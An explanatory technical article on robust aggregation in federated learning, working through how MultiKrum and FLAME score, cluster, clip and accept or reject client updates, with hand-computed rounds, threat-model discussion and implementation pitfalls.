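# Robust Aggregation in Federated Learning: How MultiKrum and FLAME Accept or Reject Client Updates

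## Federated learning and the decision to accept a client's update

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without collecting the data in one place. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters to a central server, which combines the changes. *FLTrust* (Cao et al., 2020) reports that Google uses the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, WeBank uses it to predict credit risk, and a consortium of more than ten pharmaceutical companies uses it for drug discovery.

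The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check that an update came from honest training. Robust aggregation rules combine the clients' updates while limiting the harm that a few clients can do. Two such rules, MultiKrum and FLAME, compare the updates with one another and leave some out.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name and set out the cycle that later work follows. One pass through the cycle is a round:

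1. The server draws a random sample of clients and sends each of them the current parameters of the shared model, a long vector w.
2. Each sampled client starts from w and runs stochastic gradient descent (many small corrective steps, each computed from a small batch of examples) on its own data. Client i ends with its own parameters wᵢ.
3. The client sends the server its client update, uᵢ = wᵢ − w.
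4. The server combines the n updates it has received into a single vector u and sets the new shared model to w + ηu, where η is a step size that the server chooses.

Some implementations send wᵢ instead of uᵢ. The server knows w, so it can convert between them. The choice doesn't affect the straight-line distance between two clients' vectors, because w cancels in the subtraction, but it does change the angle between them, which FLAME measures.

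Often only a small fraction of the clients are sampled in each round. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks and defences, simulates 100 clients with 10 sampled per round for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes), and 83,293 clients with 100 sampled per round for text from Reddit. A rule such as MultiKrum can use only the updates from those 10 or 100 sampled clients.

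Aggregation rules differ in step 4. The original rule, federated averaging (FedAvg), takes the mean of all the updates received. McMahan and colleagues weighted each update by the client's number of training examples. Security research usually drops these weights because clients report this number themselves, and a malicious client can overstate it to gain influence (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021, *FLAME*). Dao and colleagues found that published attack papers use both versions as the undefended baseline, so two results "against FedAvg" may not refer to the same rule. From here on, FedAvg means the equally weighted mean with no rejection.

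### Why one client can defeat an average

A Byzantine client is one that may send anything at all, through a fault or through malice. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single such client is enough to take over FedAvg, and the proof is one line. Let U be any vector whatever, and let client n send

uₙ = nU − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ₋₁).

The sum of all n updates is then nU, so their mean is U. For example, suppose a model has one parameter and nine of ten clients are honest and each send 1. The tenth client can make the mean −5 by sending −59, since (9 − 59)/10 = −5.

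Unequal weights do not prevent this attack. If the server computes λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ with fixed non-zero weights, the Byzantine client can achieve the same cancellation by dividing by its own weight λₙ. Setting λₙ to zero would stop the attack, but the server would first have to identify the Byzantine client, which is the original problem.

The exact version of the result requires the attacker to know what everyone else sent, which Blanchard and colleagues assume it does. An attacker without that knowledge cannot make the mean exactly U, but it can still move the mean as far as it likes, because a mean does not limit the size of any one term. A value of −59 among a row of ones is easy to spot, and any sensible check would reject it. But Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a few faulty machines can still considerably reduce a model's performance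 by sending only moderate values, which are difficult to detect.

### What attackers want, and what the usual threat model grants them

Attacks on the shared model have one of two aims. Untargeted poisoning tries to reduce the model's overall performance. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels in the corner of an image, but leaves it working normally on other inputs.

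Untargeted poisoning lowers main-task accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that the model gets right. A backdoor raises the backdoor success rate (BSR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's label. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits with FedAvg on 100 clients. Its error was 4% with no attack and 28% under one untargeted attack from 20 malicious clients. Under a backdoor attack from the same number of malicious clients, the error was only 2%, but the model gave every triggered image the attacker's label, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the attack.

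Nguyen and colleagues do not address untargeted poisoning because, they argue, a server can defeat it by testing the performance of each uploaded model. That assumes the server has test data. Dao and colleagues assume it has no clean data, since federated learning is meant to leave data with the clients, whereas Cao and colleagues think a hand-collected set of 100 examples is usually affordable. Much of the appeal of MultiKrum and FLAME is that they need no such data.

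The usual threat model, which lists the powers an analysis grants the attacker, gives it broad powers. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the attacker fully controls k of the n clients, with k below n/2, including their data, their training and what they send. The attacker also knows which defence the server runs, but it has no control over the server or the honest clients. Blanchard and colleagues also let the malicious clients see the honest updates and coordinate. They show that one natural rule, picking the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, withstands a single Byzantine client but fails against two that collude.

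Dao and colleagues use a weaker attacker, which controls 10% of the clients and does not know the aggregation rule. Their benchmark is therefore easier for a defence to pass than the test in the theory.

The limit is one half because a rule that only compares updates has no outside reference for what a good one looks like. If half the updates are malicious and agree with one another, the rule cannot distinguish them from the honest half. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) states a precise bound for a common form of guarantee, in which the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest updates is at most λ times the honest updates' average squared distance from that mean. If k of n updates are malicious, no rule can achieve a λ below k/(n − 2k). For 100 updates, this minimum is 1/3 with 20 malicious ones, 2 with 40, and 24.5 with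 49. With 50, no guarantee of this form is possible. Individual rules need a larger honest majority than the bound requires. The proof for Krum, the rule from which MultiKrum derives, requires 2f + 2 < n, where f is the number of malicious updates the rule is set to tolerate, so with ten updates f can be at most 3.

The condition "fewer than half the clients" must hold among the updates in each round, and the server samples clients at random. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server samples 10, the chance that at least half of the sample is malicious is about 1 in 1,500 per round. With 20 malicious clients, the chance is about 1 in 40, so this will happen repeatedly in a training run of several hundred rounds.

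### Rules that select updates and rules that combine coordinates

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, divide robust rules into two main families. Vector-wise rules, one of the two, measure the distances between updates and drop suspicious updates whole. Krum scores each update by the sum of squared distances to its nearest neighbours and keeps the one with the lowest score. MultiKrum keeps the m updates with the lowest scores and averages them. FLAME groups updates by the angles between them and discards those outside the main group, then shrinks overlong updates and adds random noise to the result.

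Dimension-wise rules aggregate updates one parameter at a time, without evaluating any update as a whole. Yin and colleagues define the two standard rules. For each parameter, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values, while the trimmed mean removes a fixed fraction of the values from each end and averages the rest.

Suppose three clients send updates to a model with two parameters: (1, 9), (2, 1) and (9, 2). The coordinate-wise median is (2, 2), which no client sent. Its first entry comes from the second client and its second entry from the third. One can't sensibly say whether the server accepted the third client's update, because it used the update's second entry and ignored the first. MultiKrum selects whole updates, so it either accepts or rejects each one. The malicious acceptance rate (MAR) and the benign acceptance rate (BAR), the shares of malicious and of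 honest updates that a rule accepts, are therefore defined only for rules that select updates. For a median or a trimmed mean, one can measure only the finished model.

The Bulyan aggregation rule accepts or rejects whole updates only in its first stage. As *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes it, Bulyan first applies Krum repeatedly to choose a set of candidate updates, then trims that set coordinate by coordinate. An acceptance rate for Bulyan can describe the first stage, but it would overstate how much of an accepted update reaches the model.

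A rule with an acceptance rate is not necessarily better than one without. *SpectralKrum* notes a weakness of coordinate-wise rules, that a vector can be small in every coordinate and still large overall. (In a model with a million parameters, a shift of 0.001 in each one adds up to a vector of length 1.) But in the same paper's experiments, Krum averaged 26–28% accuracy across attacks, below the plain coordinate-wise median. Rejecting honest updates can also increase error when nobody attacks. In Cao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 without any attack, the error rate was 16% for FedAvg, 25% for the coordinate-wise median, and 54% for Krum, which learns from one client per round and discards the other 99 updates.

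Selection also has a practical drawback, because the server must be able to compare individual updates, and an update can leak information about the data behind it. Secure aggregation, a family of protocols that reveal only the sum of the updates, protects against that leak, but *LiBRA* (2026) observes that it suits only rules that need only sums. It therefore doesn't suit rules that use distances between clients. Two servers can compute those distances together under encryption-like protection, but this can be slow. Zhang and colleagues report a time of 14,840 seconds, about four hours, for one round of an earlier protocol of this kind for FLAME, with 32 clients and a medium-sized image model.

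### IID and non-IID clients

The discussion so far has treated honest updates as a fairly tight group, but how tight depends on the clients' data. Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples come from the same distribution, as when a single dataset is shuffled and dealt out at random, and non-IID when the distributions differ between clients. Blanchard and colleagues' proof assumes that the honest clients are IID. McMahan and colleagues treated non-IID data as characteristic of federated learning, because one person's phone does not hold a representative sample of everybody's data. Honest clients with different data send different updates, which makes an unusual honest client harder to distinguish from a malicious one.

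Experimenters usually study this by dividing an ordinary dataset unevenly among simulated clients. Much of the published work on robust aggregation uses one of two schemes.

Cao and colleagues randomly split the clients into X groups, where X is the number of classes in the dataset. A training example with a given label goes to that label's group with probability q, and to each of the other groups with probability (1 − q)/(X − 1). A randomly chosen client in that group receives the example. With ten classes and q = 0.1, the second probability is also 0.9/9 = 0.1, so every group is equally likely and the data are IID. A larger q makes the data more skewed, and at q = 1 each client holds only one class.

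The worked example uses 100 clients, the 60,000 training images of the MNIST digit set, and q = 0.5. An image of a 5 goes to group 5 with probability 0.5 and to each other group with probability of about 0.056. A client in group 5 therefore gets roughly 600 images, including about 300 fives and about 33 of each other digit. Each client also has about nine others in its group with the same mix of labels. Real clients may lack this many similar peers, and a rule based on near neighbours will benefit from having them.

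Dirichlet partitioning draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of proportions that add up to one. A larger concentration parameter α means less skew, whereas a larger q means more. As α grows very large, all clients approach the same mix, and as it approaches zero, each client holds only one class, picked at random. In *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) used this method to divide CIFAR-10 among 100 clients with 500 images each. A survey, *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), lists it among the most widely used ways to simulate non-IID data.

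Values of α from different papers are hard to compare. Dao and colleagues found 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in the attack and defence papers they reviewed, and use 0.5 themselves. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) calls 0.5 severe, while *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses values as low as 0.1 for strong skew. The same α can also stand for different amounts of skew, so comparing two results requires the formula as well as the number. Hsu and colleagues spread α over the classes, so with ten equally common classes each gets a parameter of α/10, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* gives each class the full α. At α = 0.5 and ten classes, the share of any one class in a client's data averages 0.1 under both conventions, but its standard deviation is about 0.24 under the first and 0.12 under the second, compared with 0.30 if each client had only one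 class.

Measuring the distance between the clients' label mixes avoids some of this trouble. *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning* (2025) describes its partitions using the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. The same measure would apply to a label-group split.

Both schemes mainly vary the labels. Li, Diao and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos*, list other ways clients can differ. Inputs with the same label may look different, as handwriting does from person to person, or some clients may have far more data than others. They defend synthetic partitions because an experimenter can set the skew exactly, but concede that these partitions may not capture real distributions. The alternative is a dataset already divided by person. Cao and colleagues include one such dataset, smartphone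 movement recordings from 30 people, and Dao and colleagues use handwriting divided by writer and text divided by user.

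## How to run MultiKrum

Before running MultiKrum, the operator sets f, the number of malicious updates to tolerate, and m, the number of updates to accept. MultiKrum then takes the n client updates that arrive in a round. With m = 1, it is the same as Blanchard and colleagues' Krum.

### The procedure

First check that n is greater than 2f + 2. Then:

1. Compute the squared distance between every pair of updates. Subtract one update from the other parameter by parameter, square the differences and add them up. For the updates (1, 9) and (2, 1), this gives 1 + 64 = 65.
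2. For each update, sort its squared distances to the other n − 1 updates and add up the n − f − 2 smallest. The sum is the update's Krum score.
3. Accept the m updates with the lowest scores. If two scores are equal, Blanchard and colleagues take the client with the smaller identifier.
4. Average the m accepted updates with equal weights and apply the result to the shared model.

The number of neighbours in step 2 is based on the number of honest clients. If at most f updates are malicious, every honest update has at least n − f − 1 honest peers. Its score uses only n − f − 2 neighbours, so it can be computed from honest peers alone, and a distant malicious update cannot raise it. At most f of any update's neighbours can be malicious, so at least n − 2f − 2 are honest. The condition n > 2f + 2 keeps that number above zero, so a malicious update can't earn a low score purely from its closeness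 to other malicious updates.

Step 1 takes most of the time. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 updates require 45 distances and 100 require 4,950, and computing each one involves all d parameters of the model. Blanchard and colleagues give the total running time as on the order of n²(d + log n). The work therefore grows about a hundredfold with ten times as many clients per round, but only tenfold with a model ten times as large. Blanchard and colleagues also considered a more obvious rule, which examines every possible group of n − f updates and keeps the most compact one. They rejected it because the number of groups grows exponentially, reaching about 5 × 10²⁰ for 100 updates and f = 20.

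Memory can matter as much as time. A server running MultiKrum must hold all the updates in memory at once, while one running FedAvg can add each update to a running total and then delete it. A hundred updates to a model with ten million parameters, at four bytes per parameter, take up 4 GB.

Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum*, part of an open-source framework for federated learning, speeds up step 1 by computing all the distances from one matrix product, using the identity ‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2a·b. The identity is exact, but computing it introduces rounding error. Ordinary 32-bit numbers carry about seven significant digits, so if the squared lengths are around 10,000, the error is around 0.001, which may be as large as the distances between honest clients. The risk is greatest when clients send whole parameter vectors, which are long and nearly identical. Subtracting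 the current model w from each vector first leaves the distances unchanged and makes the numbers much smaller.

### One round by hand

Suppose six clients train a model with a single parameter. Five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and one malicious client sends 3.0. The operator sets f = 1 and m = 4. The condition holds, since 6 > 4, and each score uses 6 − 1 − 2 = 3 neighbours.

The squared distances from 0.8 to the other five updates are 0.01, 0.04, 0.09, 0.25 and 4.84. The three smallest add up to 0.14. The same calculation for the others gives:

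| Update | Three smallest squared distances | Krum score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 | 0.14 | accept |
| 0.9 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06 | accept |
| 1.0 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.06 | accept |
| 1.1 | 0.01, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.09 | accept |
| 1.3 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.16 | 0.29 | reject |
| 3.0 (malicious) | 2.89, 3.61, 4.00 | 10.5 | reject |

MultiKrum rejects the malicious update and the honest update of 1.3, then averages the Remaining four to get 0.95. The mean of all five honest updates is 1.02, and FedAvg would have returned 1.35. MultiKrum has therefore removed most of the malicious client's influence, though its result is slightly below the honest mean.

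That error comes from setting m to four. With six updates, the rule had to reject two, even if all six clients had been honest. A score of 0.29 isn't suspicious in itself. MultiKrum only ranks scores and has no threshold above which one counts as malicious, so it makes no use of the gap between 0.29 and 10.5, which is obvious to a person reading the table. An honest client whose data differ from everyone else's will tend to be rejected, as 1.3 was, round after round.

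### Variants that share the name

Published versions of MultiKrum differ in two respects: whether the server scores the updates once or repeatedly, and how many neighbours it counts.

Blanchard and colleagues originally described a repeated version, which they called m-Krum. The server runs Krum, sets the winning update aside, and repeats this on the rest until it has m updates. They require n − m > 2f + 2 so that enough updates remain at the last pick. The six-client round fails this condition for any m above 1, and the problem appears at the fourth pick. The first three picks are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, which leaves three updates and 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 neighbours to count. Every score is therefore zero, and the malicious 3.0 ties with the honest 0.8 and 1.3 for fourth place.

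The same paper mentions scoring the updates once and taking the m best as an alternative that takes less computation, but leaves open whether Krum's guarantee still holds. People now usually mean this version when they say MultiKrum, and Flower implements it. In *Fast and Secure Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2019) offer a proof of its resilience for m up to n − f − 2. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), however, describe their own proof in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, which allows m up to n − f, as the first.

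The neighbour count is easier to get wrong. Flower sums the n − f − 2 smallest squared distances, and so does Blades, a benchmark suite for attacks and defences (*Source code for fedlib.aggregators.multikrum*). *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) gives the count as about n − f in its main text and exactly n − f − 2 in a footnote. Bareilles and colleagues use the n − f nearest updates, but these include the update being scored, at distance zero, so there are only n − f − 1 others. They also divide the score by n − f, which does not affect the ranking.

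In the six-client round, these conventions mean three, four or five neighbours:

| Update | Score, 3 neighbours (n − f − 2) | Score, 4 neighbours (n − f − 1) | Score, 5 neighbours (n − f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 5.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 4.63 |
| 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 4.15 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 3.79 |
| 1.3 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 3.43 |
| 3.0 (malicious) | 10.5 | 14.91 | 19.75 |

Going from three neighbours to four breaks the tie between 0.9 and 1.0, but the rule accepts the same four updates. With five neighbours, the order of the honest updates reverses. Each honest client has only four honest peers, so its fifth neighbour is the malicious update, and the honest update nearest to the malicious one now has the best score. MultiKrum would accept 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, and Krum would return 1.3. The malicious update is rejected but still determines which honest updates are accepted.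 An implementation that uses "n − f neighbours" literally, without counting the update itself as one of them, has this fault whenever f updates really are malicious.

The six-client round is also a quick way to check which convention unfamiliar code uses. Before any division, the malicious update scores 10.5, 14.91 or 19.75, depending on the convention.

Some later analyses also relax the condition on f. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) give a guarantee for a variant they call Krum* whenever f is below n/2, and Bareilles and colleagues likewise require only n > 2f. With ten updates, this raises the largest permitted f from 3 to 4, but the higher limit does not automatically apply to code that uses n − f − 2 neighbours.

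### What f controls

The server has no way to determine how many updates are malicious. It is given only an upper bound, f. El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe f as a contract between the rule's designer and its user, under which the guarantee holds as long as no more than f updates are malicious. Choosing f is a separate problem. For a data centre where about 1% of machines fail each day, they suggest f = 0.01n. A failure rate can be estimated from past machine failures, but there is usually no such record for deliberate attacks, so in federated learning f is closer to an assumption about the attacker. It also has to cover the number of malicious updates in a single round, which varies.

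The value of f affects the result in two ways. It sets the number of neighbours in each score, and many operators also use it to set m, as n − f. To see both effects, add a second malicious client to the worked round that also sends 3.0. There are now seven updates, two of them malicious, and m = n − f:

| f | Neighbours | m | Malicious accepted | Honest accepted | Mean of accepted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
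| 0 | 5 | 7 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.59 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 | 1.02 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 2.27 |

When f is too low, MultiKrum has to accept malicious updates because there are too few honest ones. With f = 1, it must accept six updates, but only five are honest. In general, if k updates are malicious and m = n − f, it accepts at least k − f malicious updates, however well it ranks them.

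Setting f too high wastes honest updates, as at f = 3, and can also let malicious ones through, as at f = 4. At f = 4, each score depends on a single neighbour. The two malicious updates are identical, so each has a neighbour at distance zero and gets the best possible score. The result, 2.27, is further from the honest mean than if the server had accepted every update. Raising f lets a smaller group of clients make one another look normal. The condition n > 2f + 2 rules out both f = 3 and f = 4 here, although f = 3 happens to work with these numbers, without any guarantee.

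An operator can run Krum with the wrong f without having chosen it. In Flower's *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.krum*, the parameter that sets f, `num_malicious_nodes`, defaults to 0. On the seven updates above, Krum with f = 0 returns 1.3, the honest update closest to the malicious pair. With f = 2, it returns 0.9.

The second is dropout. If the server samples ten clients and f = 3, the condition n > 2f + 2 holds, since 10 > 8. If two clients lose their connection, n falls to 8 and the condition fails. In Blanchard and colleagues' design, the server treats a missing update as a vector of zeros, which keeps n constant. This is risky when several honest clients drop out together, because their zero vectors are identical and improve one another's scores. The server can avoid this problem by leaving out missing updates, recomputing n and checking the condition again before each aggregation.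 If the condition fails, the server can skip the round.

### What m controls

In the six-client round, m = 1 returns 0.9, m = 4 returns 0.95, m = 5 returns 1.02, and m = 6 accepts every update and returns FedAvg's 1.35. The best m equals the number of honest clients, which the operator doesn't know. The largest m that is safe from the counting failure is n − f, provided f is not too low.

With m = 1, MultiKrum becomes Krum, which uses a single client's update in each round. Even an honest client's update may be unrepresentative, because it reflects the random order of the client's training examples and whatever is unusual about its data. Averaging m independent honest updates with the same expected value divides the variance of this noise by m, so the average of four updates has half the standard deviation of one. Using only one update increased the error in the experiment by Cao and colleagues,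 where Krum had more than three times FedAvg's error with no attacker present.

According to El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui's analysis, when no client is malicious, MultiKrum trains at roughly m/n of the speed of plain averaging. With ten updates, Krum, which keeps one update, would run at about a tenth of FedAvg's speed, and MultiKrum with m = 8 would run at about four fifths. This assumes that every additional honest update is equally useful, which is more plausible when client data is IID.

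Theory gives little support for the idea that a smaller m makes MultiKrum safer by accepting only the most central updates. Bareilles and colleagues bound a rule's robustness coefficient κ*, the worst-case ratio of its squared error to the variance of the honest updates. For ten updates and f = 2, their upper bound is about 7.8 for every m from 1 to 4, then falls to about 4.4 at m = 8. The true values may be lower than these bounds, so the bounds don't prove that a larger m is always better. The experimental evidence also favors a larger m, however. Bareilles and colleagues cite several comparisons, including one in the original work on Krum, in which MultiKrum was more robust than Krum and trained faster.

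Keeping m below n − f can still help if f is set too low, because MultiKrum is forced to accept a malicious update only when m exceeds the number of honest updates. With ten updates, this happens at m = 8 once three are malicious, but at m = 4 only once seven are. The smaller m helps only if the malicious updates score worse than the honest ones. An attacker whose updates lie close to the centre benefits from a small m, because each accepted update then has a larger share of the average (a quarter at m = 4, compared with an eighth at m = 8).

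MultiKrum's definition uses a plain mean of the m accepted updates, but the Krum class in Flower has a weighting parameter that defaults to each client's number of training examples. An operator should check whether the final average uses these weights, because if it does, a malicious client whose update is accepted could overstate its number of examples and get more than a 1/m share of the average.

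### Reading a published set-up

"MultiKrum with f = 2" does not identify a rule. With ten updates per round, published descriptions lead to quite different settings:

| Description | Neighbours in each score | Updates accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and colleagues, repeated version | 6, then one fewer after each pick | at most 3 |
| El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui | 6 | at most 6 |
| Bareilles and colleagues | 7, plus the update itself | at most 8 |

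Another library, documented on Calicarpa's reference page *Krum / Multi-Krum*, sets m to n − f − 2 by default, which is 6 here. Other published experiments use m = n − f, which is 8.

*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses different settings again, which matter because the paper is the main published source of acceptance rates for MultiKrum and FLAME. Each round has ten updates, exactly one of them malicious. The server uses f = 2, counts the closest n − f = 8 updates and accepts four. Since nine of the ten updates are honest, the rule rejects at least five honest updates in every round. Counting eight updates does not cause the reversal seen in the six-client round, because each honest client has exactly eight honest peers. A second malicious client would bring the reversal back, unless the count of eight includes the update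 itself.

The appendix that lists these settings says the server selects the four clients with the "highest distance score". This is probably a slip, because MultiKrum selects the clients with the lowest scores. The paper's main text correctly says that an update with a large Krum distance is less likely to be accepted. The results also fit the standard rule, since MultiKrum accepted at most about 10% of malicious updates under ordinary backdoor attacks, and a server that preferred outliers would have accepted far more. Anyone who builds the defence from the appendix alone will reverse the selection rule. In the six-client round, that would mean accepting 3.0, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.1, whose mean of 1.55 is worse than the result with no defence.

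## How to run FLAME

The operator of FLAME sets one number, a noise level λ, and doesn't need to choose f or m. Nguyen and colleagues designed the rule for settings where the number of malicious clients is unknown and can change from round to round. FLAME assumes only that more than half of the updates are honest.

FLAME has three stages. First, a filter rejects models that point in an unusual direction. Clipping then shortens long updates, because an attacker can multiply its update to give it more weight in the average. Finally, random noise is supposed to erase whatever remains of a backdoor after both. Nguyen and colleagues do not expect the filter to catch every malicious model, since an attacker controls both the angle and the length of what it sends. They say the filter is meant to remove the models that would do the most damage.

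### The procedure

As before, w is the current shared model, wᵢ is client i's trained model, and uᵢ = wᵢ − w is its update. After n clients have reported:

1. Compute the cosine distance between every pair of local models, cᵢⱼ = 1 − (wᵢ·wⱼ)/(‖wᵢ‖‖wⱼ‖). It is 0 for two vectors that point the same way, 1 for vectors at right angles and 2 for opposite ones.
2. Pass these distances to HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, with a minimum cluster size of n/2 + 1 (rounding n/2 down). Accept the L models in the cluster it finds and reject the rest.
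3. Compute each client's distance from the shared model, eᵢ = ‖uᵢ‖, for all n clients, including the rejected ones. The clipping bound S is the median of these distances.
4. Multiply each accepted update by S/eᵢ if eᵢ is larger than S, and leave it alone otherwise.
5. Average the L clipped updates with equal weights and add the result to w.
6. Add to every parameter an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ = λS.

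In one line, the new shared model is

w + (1/L) Σ min(1, S/eᵢ) uᵢ + noise,

where the sum runs over the accepted clients. FLAME keeps no record of earlier rounds, so a client rejected in one round starts the next on equal terms.

### Why the filter accepts little more than half

HDBSCAN groups points that lie close together and marks the others as outliers. Its predecessor, DBSCAN, links points that are closer together than a distance the operator chooses in advance. The *API Reference* for hdbscan, a widely used Python library, describes HDBSCAN as running DBSCAN over a range of distances and looking for the clustering that is most stable across them, so the operator doesn't have to choose a distance.

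At a very loose threshold, every model is linked to every other, directly or through a chain of neighbours, so all n form one group. As the threshold tightens, links break and pieces split off from the group. Models in a piece smaller than the minimum size become outliers. Because the minimum is more than half of the models, at most one group can reach it at any threshold, and that group can only shrink. Eventually a break would leave no piece large enough, and FLAME accepts the group as it stood just before that break.

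If outlying members drop off one at a time, the group shrinks to n/2 + 1. It ends up larger only if it breaks into sizeable pieces first. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, 60 of the 100 clients were honest, and the reported detection rates imply that the filter accepted about 58 models.

Debian's *_tree.pyx*, a packaged copy of scikit-learn's tree-handling code, confirms this. At each break, it discards the smaller piece as long as the larger one meets the minimum size. When the whole tree yields a single cluster, the code labels only the points that stayed in it to the tightest threshold. Nguyen and colleagues describe this last step a little differently, saying that HDBSCAN computes a stability score for every group above the minimum size and returns the group with the best score. By that description, HDBSCAN could return a larger group if it survived over a wide range of distances.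 The scikit-learn code can't, because it counts the nested groups as one cluster and so has no separate stability scores to compare.

### Ten clients by hand

Suppose ten clients send updates that all lie in one plane, and measure each one's direction in degrees. For simplicity, the angles here are between the updates themselves. Eight honest clients point at 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 10 and 14 degrees, and two malicious clients at 30 and 31. The minimum cluster size is 10/2 + 1 = 6. Cosine distance increases with the angle, so the gaps between neighbouring directions determine the order in which the links break:

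| Largest gap still linked | Groups | Qualifying group |
|---|---|---|
| 16° | all ten together | all ten |
| 4° | 0 to 14; 30 and 31 | eight honest |
| 3° | 0 to 10; 14; 30 and 31 | seven honest |
| 2° | 0 to 7; 10; 14; 30 and 31 | six honest |
| 1° | 0 to 2; 4 and 5; 7; 10; 14; 30 and 31 | none |

The filter accepts the six clients from 0 to 7 degrees. It rejects the two malicious clients and the honest clients at 10 and 14 degrees, so the MAR is 0 and the BAR is 75%.

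In the second row, the 16-degree gap separates the honest clients from the malicious ones exactly. It is four times as wide as any other gap, but the procedure continues until it reaches the minimum size. MultiKrum similarly made no use of the obvious jump in scores in the six-client round. If the clients at 30 and 31 degrees had been honest but had unusual data, the filter would have accepted the same six clients and rejected four honest ones.

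Nguyen and colleagues criticise earlier defences that always split the updates into two clusters and discard the smaller one, because this may remove many honest models when there is no attacker. FLAME's filter only partly solves this problem, since it can still discard almost half of the models when every client is honest. In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of detection methods in general, including FLAME.

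### Two library defaults to change

scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.HDBSCAN* and hdbscan both leave `allow_single_cluster` off by default. With this setting off, HDBSCAN never returns the cluster that began as the whole set. A majority minimum permits no other cluster, so the code marks every model as an outlier, and the server has nothing to average. FLAME needs the option on.

The other setting is `min_samples`, which Nguyen and colleagues set to 1. *Source code for hdbscan.hdbscan_* defines it as the number of points in the neighbourhood that HDBSCAN uses to measure how crowded the area around a point is. Larger values push isolated points further from all the others. At 1, HDBSCAN uses the plain distances without this adjustment. If the operator leaves `min_samples` unset, it defaults to the minimum cluster size, which is 6 in the ten-client round.

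Whether the six points include the point itself can change which clients the filter accepts. The documentation by McInnes and colleagues includes it, and the filter then still accepts the clients from 0 to 7 degrees. Some of the library's routines use six other points instead, and the filter then accepts the clients at 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and 10 degrees and rejects the honest client at 0. With `min_samples` at 1, both ways of counting give the same result.

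An operator can test an installation with the ten directions by computing their ten-by-ten table of cosine distances, passing it to HDBSCAN with the metric set to "precomputed", and checking that it returns the six expected clients.

### Whole models or updates

Nguyen and colleagues write of angles between updates, but their Algorithm 1 and their formula for cosine distance use the whole local models wᵢ. The difference matters more than it may seem. Take a shared model w = (100, 0) and three clients:

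| Client | Update | Whole model | Angle to A, between updates | Angle to A, between whole models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 1) | (100, 1) | – | – |
| B | (0, 10) | (100, 10) | 0° | 5.1° |
| C | (0, −1) | (100, −1) | 180° | 1.1° |

A's nearest neighbour is B when we compare updates, but C when we compare whole models. B's update points in the same direction as A's and is ten times as large, while C's points in the opposite direction.

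When the shared model w has a much larger norm than the updates uᵢ and uⱼ, the cosine distance between the two whole models is approximately ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖²/(2‖w‖²), if we ignore any difference between the updates parallel to w. Apart from the constant factor, this is the squared distance MultiKrum uses. The filter in Algorithm 1 therefore comes close to clustering the updates by Euclidean distance, which makes FLAME more similar to MultiKrum than their descriptions suggest.

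One advantage that Nguyen and colleagues claim for cosine distance therefore holds only when the filter compares updates. They argue that an attacker cannot affect the filter by scaling up an update, because scaling doesn't change the angle between updates. But it does change the angle between whole models, as client B shows. A filter on whole models may therefore catch a scaled-up malicious update by its length. It may also reject an honest client whose update is long, perhaps because the client has more data and trains for more steps.

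Anyone who publishes a FLAME result should state whether the cosine distances were computed between whole models or between updates. An operator who follows Algorithm 1 literally, and so compares whole models, should compute the cosines in 64-bit arithmetic. If the shared model w has length 1,000 and two updates of length 1 are at right angles to each other and to w, the cosine distance between the whole models is about 0.000001. The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so they allow only about 17 distinct values between that distance and zero.

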